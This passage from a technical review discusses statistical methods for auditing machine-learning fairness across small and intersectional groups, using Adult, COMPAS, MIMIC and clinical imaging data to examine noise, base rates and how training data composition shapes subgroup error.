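The correction is also too small for the smallest groups. It estimates the squared standard error as r(1 − r)/n, where r is the measured rate. For one person, r is either 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero and the correction subtracts nothing, even though one-person scores are the noisiest. For ten people, the estimate is 10% too low on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n fixes this for groups of two or more, but no formula can estimate the noise from one person's result. The analysis of race by age is less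 reliable than the analysis of race or age alone because many of its groups have only one member.

### Enough accuracy instead of equal accuracy

Each added attribute multiplies the number of intersectional groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups for a plausible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Dividing the COMPAS file into that many groups would leave an average of fewer than three people in each.

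One earlier answer, from Michael Kearns and colleagues in 2018, was to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass. It also discourages data collection. Suppose accuracy is 70 points lower for one group than overall. If the group's share of the data rises from 1% to 20% and the gap stays the same, the weighted gap rises from 0.007 to 0.14 and the model looks less fair. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.014.)

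Himmelreich and colleagues want a measure that holds every group to the same standard, applies its idea of fairness without exceptions, and doesn't reward anyone for collecting less data or making predictions they know are wrong. They propose replacing equality with sufficiency, which means the model must be accurate enough for every group. The best argument for this is that a developer can reach equality by making the model worse for the groups it serves well, which helps nobody and wouldn't help the model meet a minimum standard. Sufficiency also matches what a patient or doctor needs to know, which is how far to trust the model for this patient, regardless of how accurate it is for others.

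The two proposed measures both start from each group's accuracy plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. They differ in whether the evidence must show that a gap exists or that it doesn't.

- The optimist presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise. The measure is the lowest upper limit of any group.
- The pessimist presumes that it is not good enough. The measure is the lowest lower limit of any group.

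In the example of 100 groups with a true accuracy of 80%, the unluckiest group scores about 66%, with an interval from 55% to 77%. That group would probably determine both results, so the optimist would report 77% and the pessimist 55%. Even the optimist's figure is below the true 80%, because it comes from the worst of 100 noisy results, much as the largest difference does. The Bonferroni correction would widen the group's interval to between about 44% and 88%. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that they do not deal with multiple testing in depth, and they present the two measures as illustrations.

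Their results on Adult show how much the choice matters. The group that determines the optimist's figure is White men in their fifties, with 4,256 people, an accuracy of 80.2% and an upper limit of 81.2%. The pessimist's figure comes from ten men in their sixties in the "Other" race category. Their lower limit is 69.0%, which implies a measured accuracy of about 87%. The model did better on these ten men than on the White men in their fifties, and they set the pessimist's figure only because there are so few of them. (All these accuracies include people the models had trained on, so they are probably too high.)

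A model tested on a table with tiny groups will therefore nearly always fail a pessimist's audit. That may be the right outcome where a wrong prediction can do serious harm, and it gives the developer a reason to collect more data. The optimist's measure can discourage collecting data, since a badly served group passes as long as the data on it stay scarce. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 tabular datasets by retraining models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the group that set each result. The optimist's figure tended to rise with more data. This is reassuring about these datasets, but developers still have a reason not to collect more data where it would reveal a failure.

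The normal approximation also gives unreliable limits for very small groups. In one dataset, the pessimist's lower limit for a group with a single member was −11%, which is impossible for an accuracy. If all the models had classified that person correctly, the lower limit would have been 100%, even though it was based on one person.

### Tests of equality that adapt to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equality as the target but choose the test according to the group's size. Their main measure is statistical parity, the difference between the share of a group and the share of everyone else that the model marks positive. They sort the test rows into four cells by whether the prediction is positive and whether the person is in the group. If every cell has at least 30 people, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap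 by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

If any cell has fewer, they switch to a Bayesian method with a flat prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each cell. They combine the prior with the real counts, draw many sets of plausible rates and use the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. With either method, they report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

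In an extreme example from Adult, one test set included two girls under 18 in the "Other" race category, and the results imply that the model marked neither as a high earner. The ordinary and bootstrap intervals for the gap both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, correctly showing that almost nothing is known about this group. For the 1,522 Black people in the same analysis, the ordinary and Bayesian intervals agreed to within a fraction of a point.

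The cut-off of 30 hardly matters. Over 20 random splits of Adult and all its groups, the procedure reported 1,097 violations with a cut-off of 30 and 1,098 with a cut-off of 10. A cut-off of one gave 1,159, and the extra 62 probably come from using the normal approximation on groups too small for it. The prior matters more. For the two girls, a prior based on the training data lowered the top of the interval from +48.8 to +3.7 points, so the interval depends partly on the analyst's assumptions.

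The argument for keeping equality as the standard is that discrimination is judged by comparing groups. A minimum accuracy of 80% would accept a model that is right for 99% of White applicants and 81% of Black applicants, although many people would call that unfair. Testing for equality also avoids deciding how much accuracy is enough. The adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues can also detect small differences in large groups that a fixed tolerance of ten points misses. For one large group in Adult, the gap was within that tolerance but clearly different from zero. For a small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the fixed tolerance in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the adaptive test found no violation in any split.

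Statistical parity is a weaker part of the proposal. If base rates differ between groups, a model that predicts every outcome correctly will violate it, and the developer could improve the score only by making wrong predictions. This is one of the incentives that Himmelreich and colleagues want to avoid. Ferrara and colleagues also apply their method to the true positive rate, which avoids this problem but gives wider intervals.

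Ferrara and colleagues criticise Himmelreich and colleagues for relying on the normal approximation even in small groups. The objection is sound, but an auditor could meet it by calculating the optimist's and pessimist's limits with Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The main disagreement is about what each group is entitled to from the model, which better statistical methods cannot settle.

#### Groups too small to fail the test

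Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a group must be for any result to show that it is at a disadvantage. If the model marks half of all people negative, at least nine members of a group of ten must get negative predictions to show a disadvantage. If it marks 90% negative, no disadvantage can be shown for a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them get negative predictions.

Passing such a test is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. To support a claim of equality, an auditor must choose the largest acceptable gap and show that the whole interval lies within it. By the earlier sample-size formula, a group with an accuracy of 90% needs about 138 people for a margin of five points, and even then the interval fits within a five-point limit only if the measured gap is zero. The pessimist's approach comes closest to this, because the pessimist withholds approval until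 the data justify it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on the adaptive test with a score called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If a group's gap is −12 points with an interval from −20 to −4, its significant excess is 4 points. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. The paper uses the idea in training because a model trained to remove every measured gap may lose accuracy by correcting random differences in sparse groups.

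Significant excess counts only the part of a gap that is statistically significant. This makes sense as a training signal, but as a measure of fairness it tends to understate real gaps in small groups, whereas the summaries that Lum and colleagues criticised overstate them. A developer could also lower the score by testing on fewer people. The corrected variance instead estimates the true disparity.

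### Searching clinical data for badly served groups

All these methods use groups listed in advance. Two papers from 2026 instead use an algorithm to search for groups on which a medical model does badly. The search compares many groups and keeps those with the largest gaps, so these gaps will usually be too large, for the same reason that the largest measured difference is too large.

Neher and Wolfson (2026) propose the "unfairness tree" in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. It starts with all patients and tests whether the difference between predicted and actual risk varies with any recorded characteristic, such as age or blood pressure. To judge significance, it shuffles the pairs of predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times and checks how often chance produces an equally strong pattern. If a characteristic passes, the tree splits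 the patients at the value where the pattern is strongest and repeats the process in each group, up to five levels deep.

In simulations with 1,000 people and no real differences, the tree split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. It split in 94% of runs when the model was badly wrong for certain groups. But when the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible in only 6% of runs, so a tree without splits is weak evidence of equal performance.

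Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 heart-attack patients from GUSTO-I, a drug trial from the early 1990s. They trained six models to predict death within 30 days on 20% of the patients, searched for groups in another 60% and used the last 20% to check the results. The six models performed similarly overall, but their errors varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. One of the more complex models underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, a group that a conventional audit by race or sex would not have defined.

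Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for subgroups in 223,228 chest X-rays rather than in tabular data. Their model predicted whether the heart was enlarged, and they clustered the test images by its predictions and by features from a second model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups they found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray. The smallest discovered group had 223 images, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the range across the discovered groups.

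Clustering by prediction puts images with similar predictions in the same group, which may explain some of the measured gaps. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model called nearly every image positive. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2% of the other images as negative. This was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. Several of the other groups could not be clearly described using the recorded attributes, which would make it hard for a hospital to warn doctors about them.

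Neher and Wolfson warn that the smallest groups at the ends of their trees are unstable, and they suggest a minimum of 50 patients. They also describe the estimated gaps as exploratory, because the method does not yet provide valid confidence intervals for groups chosen by searching the same data. Testing the groups on new patients avoids that problem but requires enough new patients in each group. If the minimum of 50 applies to the 60% of patients used for the search, a group of that size has about 17 members in the test set. At a death rate of 10%, one or two of them would die, which is too few to confirm or refute what the search found.

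## Base rates and the high accuracy of some disadvantaged groups

More test rows make a group's measured accuracy more precise, but the figure can still mislead because accuracy depends on the group's base rate as well as on how well the model works. On Adult, for example, the logistic regression by Ding and colleagues was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%). Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the model worked unusually well for both groups.

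### Accuracy against a constant prediction

According to Ding and colleagues, the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and Adult's threshold of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual incomes. It was at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that always predicted an income of $50,000 or less would therefore be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

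The table compares the model with that constant prediction. The base rates come from the Adult training set. The model's accuracy for men and for people who are not Black follows from its overall accuracy and the group sizes.

| Group | Base rate | Always "no" | Logistic regression | Gain in points | Share of the constant's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.9% | 89.1% | 92.7% | 3.6 | 33% |
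| Men | 30.6% | 69.4% | 81% | 12 | 38% |
| Black | 12.4% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 3.8 | 31% |
| Not Black | 25.3% | 74.7% | 84% | 10 | 38% |
| Everyone | 24.1% | 75.9% | 85% | 9 | 38% |

The model's accuracy is more than 11 points higher for women than for men, but it beats the constant prediction by 12 points for men and by less than 4 for women.

The last column is not a neutral measure either. The constant prediction is wrong about every positive case, so its error rate equals the base rate. Subtracting the model's errors and dividing by the base rate gives:

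share of errors removed = true positive rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) / base rate

If a model found 60% of high earners and wrongly flagged 7% of everyone else in both sexes, it would make 44% fewer errors than the constant prediction among men but only 3% fewer among women. The small gain for women on Adult therefore does not prove that the model is worse at recognising high earners among women than among men. The true positive rate measures this directly, and Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on Adult missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

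Base rates explain most of the accuracy gap between women and men in a weaker logistic regression by Le Quy and colleagues. The model correctly identified 31.9% of high-earning women and 30.1% of high-earning men, and it correctly classified 95.2% of the other women and 94.3% of the other men. Since 11.4% of women and 31.3% of men in their cleaned file were high earners, these rates imply an accuracy of 88.0% for women and 74.2% for men. If women had the men's base rate and the model's error rates stayed the same, accuracy for women would be 75.4%, so base rates account for more than 12 of the 14 points in the gap. The model was also slightly less accurate for women than always predicting "no", which would be correct 88.6% of the time.

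On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients, the same method predicted that nobody would default. Its accuracy was therefore 79% for women and 76% for men, which are simply the shares of each group that did not default. It also received perfect scores on two of the survey's fairness measures, because its true and false positive rates were zero for both sexes.

### Moving the income threshold

The reconstruction of Adult contains incomes in dollars, so Ding and colleagues could test other thresholds, from $6,000 to about $70,000. They used 32,094 training rows and 13,755 test rows, about 7% fewer in total than the reconstruction has, probably because they dropped rows with missing values. For each threshold, they trained gradient-boosted trees and measured the accuracy, the gap between men and women in the share predicted positive, and the gap in the true positive rate. All three varied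 substantially with the threshold.

They then applied three methods for equalising the share marked positive. One transforms the features before training, one constrains the model during training, and one adjusts the finished model's predictions separately for each group. Equalising the shares reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000.

This is probably because a model marks few people of either sex positive when the income threshold is high, so a fairness method has few predictions to change. In Le Quy and colleagues' results at $50,000, the model marked about 8% of women and 13% of men positive. Near the median income, about half of all people are positive cases, and the gap between the sexes can be much larger. Testing a method only on the standard Adult task may therefore understate how many predictions must change to make a model fair.

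The threshold also affected the trade-off between fairness measures. The method that constrains training enforced equality in the share marked positive, but the gap in the true positive rate still rose steadily with the threshold. Ding and colleagues tuned the method that transforms the features at the $50,000 threshold, so the tuning may explain some of its poorer performance at other thresholds.

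At high thresholds, the confidence intervals for the gap in the true positive rate became too wide for a useful comparison of methods. About 4,560 of the test rows belong to women, and roughly 500 of these are positive at a threshold of $50,000. If the model finds half of the positives, the margin of error for the women's true positive rate is ±4.4 points. At a threshold that only 3% of women exceed, there are about 137 positives and the margin grows to ±8.4 points. The margin for women's accuracy, however, shrinks from about ±0.9 points at 90% accuracy to ±0.5 at 97%. Raising the threshold thus makes accuracy look more reliable, even though the model's ability to find high earners is measured less precisely.

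*FETA* (2022) set the income threshold at $30,000, citing the experiment as evidence that unfairness was most severe there. That is a demanding test of a fairness method, but the result is weak evidence of the size of gaps at other thresholds. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the median income by default and also reports how its results change at other thresholds, which is more informative.

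Even when the income threshold is set at the median, a group's base rate depends on which people are included. In newer census data for California, *Smallset Timelines* (2022) kept the threshold at $36,000 and changed only the rules for including people. The share of women above the threshold fell from 43.8% to 29.4%.

### Measures that depend on the base rate

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of a model with the same true and false positive rates at two base rates. The table adds accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracies on positive and negative cases.

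| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 68% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 95% |
| Precision | 94% | 47% |
| F1 score | 79% | 56% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.918 | 0.463 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The precision-recall curve plots it against the true positive rate at every possible cut-off. When positive cases are rare, accuracy rises because the model gets most negatives right, while precision falls because there are few true positives and many more negatives that can produce false alarms. An auditor could therefore conclude that the model favours the group with the lower base rate when using accuracy, or that it fails that group when using precision. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists other measures that change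 with the base rate, including the Matthews correlation coefficient.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate by definition, because it compares positive cases with negative cases in pairs, however many there are of each. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that show the contrast. Take each positive case's score as the cut-off in turn, and average over the positive cases:

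AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false positive rate / share of all people above the cut-off)

The base rate appears explicitly in the second formula. The division also gives most weight to errors among the highest scores, where few people score above the cut-off. Members of a group with a low base rate mostly have low scores, so correcting errors among them improves the area only slightly. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model's risk estimates are correct for one group and that group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that raises the area most will almost certainly be within the other group.

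A developer who selects models by this measure may therefore favour the group with more positive cases. This happened in simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, and in one version the AUC for the 1% group fell. That group had only 100 people and so about one positive case, which makes its AUC very noisy, although the simulation was repeated on 20 datasets. On Adult, COMPAS, MIMIC and a table of law students, the effect was mild and the results were mixed where base rates were similar. The effect grew as the groups' base rates moved further apart.

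#### The cost of avoiding accuracy

Measures that do not depend on the base rate use fewer people, which is a drawback for small groups. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people between two groups and the four cells of the confusion matrix. The gap in accuracy between the groups could take many values at any base rate and was undefined only if a group had no members. With few positive cases, the gap in the true positive rate could take only a few values and was often undefined.

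They then trained six kinds of model on samples of about 1,100 people from Adult, and again the gap in accuracy between men and women was among the most stable measures. In the most extreme sample, 1% of people were high earners, which left about two high-earning women in each test set, so it is unsurprising that the gap in the true positive rate was unstable. But the researchers had given men and women the same base rate in every sample, which removes the main reason that accuracy misleads on the full dataset. The experiment therefore does not show that accuracy gaps measure the right thing, even though they are stable.

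The AUC has a different weakness, which is that it does not measure the errors a model makes at a particular cut-off. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for subgroup evaluation, includes two case studies on medical images. On skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because of their base rates, but no difference in AUC was significant. On chest X-rays, the AUC also did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the share of X-rays with signs of disease that the model wrongly marked as clear did. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but a single cut-off produced different error rates. Patients experience those errors, so a similar AUC does not mean that the model treats the groups equally.

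### Why the best possible model can score unequally

Switching to measures whose definitions do not depend on the base rate does not guarantee equal scores either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently on groups whose data differ. They define this model as one that gives every person the true probability of a positive outcome, given the recorded features.

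In an invented example, the only feature divides people into low-risk and high-risk types. The outcome is positive for 10% of low-risk people and 70% of high-risk people in every group. The model predicts a positive outcome for high-risk people and a negative outcome for low-risk people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk type | 80% | 40% |
| High-risk type | 20% | 60% |
| Base rate | 22% | 46% |
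| Accuracy | 86% | 78% |
| True positive rate | 64% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 33% |

The model treats people of the same type identically, and no other rule using this feature would be more accurate for either group. Its true and false positive rates still differ between the groups, because B's positive and negative cases contain a different mix of types from A's. Those rates stay constant across base rates only if positive cases have the same mix of features in both groups and negative cases do too, which Pfohl and colleagues call label shift. The example is covariate shift, in which the mix of features differs between groups but people with the same features have the same risk. In other situations, people with the same features have a different risk depending on their group, perhaps because the table lacks an important fact.

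Ding and colleagues point to the related result that a model cannot be calibrated for two groups with different base rates and also have equal error rates for both, unless it is always right. A model is calibrated if its risk estimates match the outcomes, so that 30% of the people it gives a risk of 30% turn out positive.

#### Controlling for the differences

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The evaluator chooses a control variable, which can be the features, the label or the model's score. The evaluator weights each person in the whole test set in proportion to the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the group. This makes the weighted test set resemble the group in that variable, and the evaluator compares the model's performance on the weighted test set with its performance on the group.

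In the example, A and B are equally large, and the model is right for 82% of everyone and 78% of B. If we reweight the population to match B's mix of 40% low-risk and 60% high-risk people, the model's accuracy becomes 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%. This equals its accuracy on B, so the mix of types explains the whole difference.

A useless model that answers "no" for everyone can pass the same check. It is right for 78% of A and 54% of B, a gap of 24 points. Its accuracy on the population weighted to match B is also 54%, so controlling for features again accounts for the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Controlling for features cannot distinguish an unavoidable difference from one that arises because a model learned badly, for instance from too few rows. Auditors often want to know which of these explains a difference for the small groups in tabular benchmarks.

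The method was applied to census data from California, in which the base rate for an income over $50,000 was 20% for Hispanic people and 50% for White people. Always answering "no" would therefore be right for 80% of Hispanic people and 50% of White people. Features explained much of the difference in performance between groups on the income task, but generally not on the public health insurance task, where knowing people's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly all groups.

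The group "Other", which combined several small groups including American Indians and Pacific Islanders, had 8,910 people in the income data, less than 1% of the total. The model's risk estimates for this group were inaccurate. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not correct them, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the cause. If so, this is a learning error, even though the group has thousands of rows.

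#### When the differences are unjust

Equal accuracy is a poor target in the invented example because the available feature can't improve the predictions for B, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make deliberate mistakes about A. Pfohl and colleagues are right that unequal accuracy does not by itself prove that the model is defective.

But a control variable can reflect discrimination. If employers kept Black workers out of well-paid occupations, controlling for occupation compares those workers with other people in badly paid jobs, which hides the exclusion that helped produce the gap. The method tests whether the model performs similarly on similar people, but it cannot determine whether the differences between the groups are acceptable or who should bear the resulting errors. If a positive prediction in the example meant detention before trial, a third of the people in B who would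 not reoffend would be detained, compared with 8% in A.

A gap that the features explain may also be avoidable. The model in the example is the best possible one for a single feature, but a second feature might separate the people it now gets wrong. A developer who stops at that explanation would miss this option.

The labels may also be unjust, like the re-arrests in COMPAS, which depend partly on policing. Pfohl and colleagues note that one cannot detect such a bias from the observed data without outside knowledge of how it arose. They limit their argument to cases where accurate prediction serves the fairness goal and the data are unbiased and representative, and they leave open whether it is right to predict unequal outcomes at all.

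Weighting does not reduce the sampling error of a small group either, because the comparison still uses the group's own measured accuracy, which may come from only 20 test rows.

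## Experiments that change a group's share of the training data

A model may do badly on a group because the group is hard to predict or because the training data contains too few of its rows. Controlling for features cannot show which is the cause, but researchers can investigate by changing the training rows, retraining the model and testing each version on people left out of training.

### Which errors more rows can remove

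*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by Chen and colleagues splits a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. For example, if 30% of people with a certain woman's recorded features earn over $50,000, the best prediction for her is that she does not, which is wrong 30% of the time.

Suppose a researcher trains 100 models on 100 different samples, and 80 of them predict "no" for her. The majority prediction is also the best prediction, so the bias is zero. The variance is 20%, the share of models that predict "yes". A model picked at random is wrong 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of the time. With more training rows, more of the models predict "no", and the error falls towards 30% but never below it.

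Adding rows can also increase the error for a small group. Suppose 100 models, each trained on a different sample, predict the label of a woman whose label has a 70% chance of being "no". If the models are too simple to capture her group's pattern, 80 of them might predict "yes", which gives an expected error of 62%. Larger samples push the error towards 70% because more of the models predict "yes". A small group is at risk of this when its pattern differs from the majority's and most of the added rows belong to the majority.

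Chen and colleagues describe the effect of sample size with a learning curve for each group:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training rows, α sets the size of the error that more rows can remove, and β sets how fast that error shrinks. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited rows, which consists of noise and any bias inherent to the type of model. A simulation in the same paper illustrates that extrapolating to δ is unreliable.

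### Adult with 1,000 to 10,000 training rows

For their main test on Adult, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on 80% of the 32,561 rows, without the sex column. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women in the test set (±6.4 points) and 38.8% of the high-earning men (±2.6). The margin is wider for women because a fifth of the file contains only about 236 high-earning women. The six-point gap has a combined margin of about ±6.9, so this test alone does not rule out equal rates.

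They then varied the number of training rows and averaged the results over 50 trials at each size. The gap in the false negative rate fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. At Adult's proportions, 1,000 rows include about 36 high-earning women and 10,000 include about 360.

The fitted curves imply that a gap of about four points would remain with unlimited data from the same source. The gap in the false positive rate would be about eight points, roughly the same as the 7.8 points in the main test (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women). Noise probably explains part of the remaining gaps, since a nearest-neighbour method estimated the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

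For some people, adding a column to the data might improve predictions more than adding rows. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available columns may predict managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer categories of managerial job could reduce the gap. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's rows.

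### Hospital notes and the smaller ethnic groups

The experiment on MIMIC-III used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from the frequencies of 10,000 common words in notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model's error was highest for patients in the "Other" category and lowest for Hispanic patients, with the large White group in between. Chen and colleagues remark that the smaller groups tend towards the extremes. Because the features came from text, the results may not carry over to models that use laboratory values and vital signs.

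Chance tends to spread small groups' scores apart, but a statistical test rejected equal error across the five groups (p < 0.001). Group size explains the order of the error rates poorly. "Other", the second-largest group, had the highest death rate (18.4%), and Hispanic patients had the lowest (10.3%). These two groups also had the most extreme error rates. Death rates don't fully explain the differences in error either, because Black patients had a death rate (10.9%) similar to that of Hispanic patients but a very different error rate.

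Larger training sets reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. Cancer patients were an exception, with error rates that ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups and learning curves that suggested more patients of the same kind would not help. For these patients, Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more information per patient, such as laboratory results and a more detailed history.

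### A formula for dividing the rows

Those experiments changed the size of the training set but not its composition. Chen and colleagues changed the composition in one experiment, which used book reviews from the website Goodreads. They kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to an equal number. In the full data, the error in predicting ratings was higher for books by women, but by the end of the experiment it was far lower for them than for books by men.

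Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied composition systematically. Their formula separates the effect of a group's own rows from the effect of all rows:

group's error ≈ a × (own rows)^(−p) + b × (all rows)^(−q) + δ

If each group has its own model, other groups' rows are useless and b is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, every row is equally useful and a is zero. Many cases lie in between. For example, two groups may gain the same amount of income from each year of education but start from different levels. Everyone's rows help the model learn the gain per year of education, but only a group's own rows help it learn that group's starting level.

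Suppose a researcher can afford a fixed number of rows and wants the lowest error over the whole population. Only the first term depends on how the rows are divided. At the best division, moving a row from one group to another gains nothing, which happens when

training share is proportional to (population share × a)^(1/(p + 1))

If p = 1 and a is the same for everyone, the exponent is a half. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then get √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 25% of the rows.

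Compared with a proportional sample, this cuts the first term by 60% for the small group and raises it by 20% for the large one. The population-weighted average of the term falls by 20%. Overrepresenting the small group therefore improves overall accuracy too, because its first few hundred rows improve the model more than the same number added to a group that already has thousands.

The best share of 25% in the worked example depends heavily on the exponent p. With p = 0.1, the best share is only 12%. Rolf and colleagues estimated exponents between about 0.02 and 0.21 for their tabular datasets. These exponents differ between groups, whereas the allocation formula assumes the same exponent for all groups. The case for giving a group a much larger share of the training data than it has of the population is therefore weaker for these datasets than in the worked example.

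### Changing the mix in Adult and online-course data

Two of the five datasets in Rolf and colleagues' experiments are tabular. One is Adult, with men and women as the groups. The other has records of people who took online courses from Harvard and MIT in 2013, and the task is to predict who earned a certificate. People with at most a secondary education are the smaller group in that dataset and make up 16% of the rows.

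The researchers fixed the training set at 10,771 rows for Adult and 3,897 for the courses, then varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They trained random forests and repeated each setting ten times. Over the middle range of shares, the error for each group changed, but the overall error stayed nearly the same.

The table shows errors calculated from the paper's fitted curves. The calculation multiplies by the published constants directly, because squaring them first, as the paper's notation suggests, would give impossibly low error for women. Error is the share of wrong predictions for Adult and 100 × (1 − AUC) for the courses.

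| Group | With 50 of its own rows | With only its own rows |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Adult, men | 19.4 | 17.4 |
| Courses, secondary education or less | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Courses, more education | 3.3 | 2.5 |

If men and women are weighted equally, as in the experiment, the implied overall error on Adult is 12.2% whether women make up a quarter or half of the training rows. A developer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer either mix.

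Accuracy also changes modestly for the two sexes, and the model makes fewer errors on women than on men even when it has trained on almost no women. Women's low base rate accounts for much of this difference. Changing the proportion of women in the training data could affect the false negative rate, which Chen and colleagues tested, more than it affects accuracy.

A group's own training rows mattered more when the model had access to sex and to the categories "husband" and "wife". The implied fall in men's error is then 3.4 points instead of 2.0. The extra columns let the model learn patterns specific to one sex, which it can learn only from that sex's rows.

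The fits start at 50 training rows per group, so they exclude the smallest groups in these tables, for which each additional row may matter most.

#### Reweighting instead of collecting

A developer who cannot collect more rows from a small group can give its existing rows more weight. Rolf and colleagues weighted each row by its group's population share divided by its training share. Each row from a group with 10% of the population but 1% of the training data would get a weight of ten. The weighting had little effect on Adult and the course data, and it increased the error on a set of Goodreads reviews. Counting 50 people ten times increases their influence on the model but adds no information about the rest of their group, and the model may fit their peculiarities more closely. Across the five datasets, reweighting and related methods helped most when one group was almost absent from training.

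#### How far the formula holds

Rolf and colleagues also tried using the formula to plan data collection. From a pilot sample of 5,000 Goodreads reviews, they estimated what share of a new sample should come from history books to minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. For a new sample of 40,000, estimates from ten pilots ranged from 0.002% to 82%, while a direct search found that 7% was best. A pilot can show whether a group's own rows help, but these pilots did not give a reliable estimate of how many to collect for a much larger dataset.

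*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied subgroup shares in three datasets, including one of skin-lesion images, and also found that curves of this kind shifted a lot with small changes in the data. Straight lines were more reliable. Their slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so balanced accuracy rose noticeably with a group's share for some groups and not at all for others. Low representation alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a group would gain from more rows.

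The source of the added rows also matters. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added patients from one type of hospital admission to a training set from the same or another type. Accuracy for Asian patients fell in seven of the nine combinations, rose in one and did not change in one. The correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in their share of the training data was −0.28 (p = 0.47). This is a weak test of representation, because their share never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The largest fall in accuracy, 4.2 points, was for urgent admissions after emergency patients were added.

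### When a larger dataset leaves a larger gap

The census comparison by Ding and colleagues seems to contradict the results on Adult, because a much larger dataset left a wider gap in the true positive rate between White and Black people. They explain this by contrasting income prediction with face recognition. IBM reported that its system's error for darker-skinned women fell tenfold after retraining on more diverse images. A clear photograph usually contains enough information for a correct answer, so better training can push the error towards zero for everyone. But the ten features in the income task do not determine what someone earns, so even the best model will make mistakes. Which group has more of these mistakes depends partly on base rates, which reflect social inequality.

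The findings are compatible because the experiments cover different parts of the learning curve. Chen and colleagues started from 1,000 rows, when variance was still large, and they predict from their own curves that a gap will remain even with unlimited data. Ding and colleagues started from almost 50,000 rows, when most of the gain from adding more may already have been made. Rolf and colleagues held the total number of rows fixed, so their results concern the demographic makeup of the data.

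The share of people earning over $50,000 also differs between the two census datasets, at about 24% in Adult and 37% in the 2018 task. A higher share by itself tends to raise true positive rates and can change the gap between groups. Accuracy fell from 86.4% on Adult to 80.8% on the 2018 task, even though the 2018 task has more rows. Training on random subsets of the 2018 data would isolate the effect of training set size.

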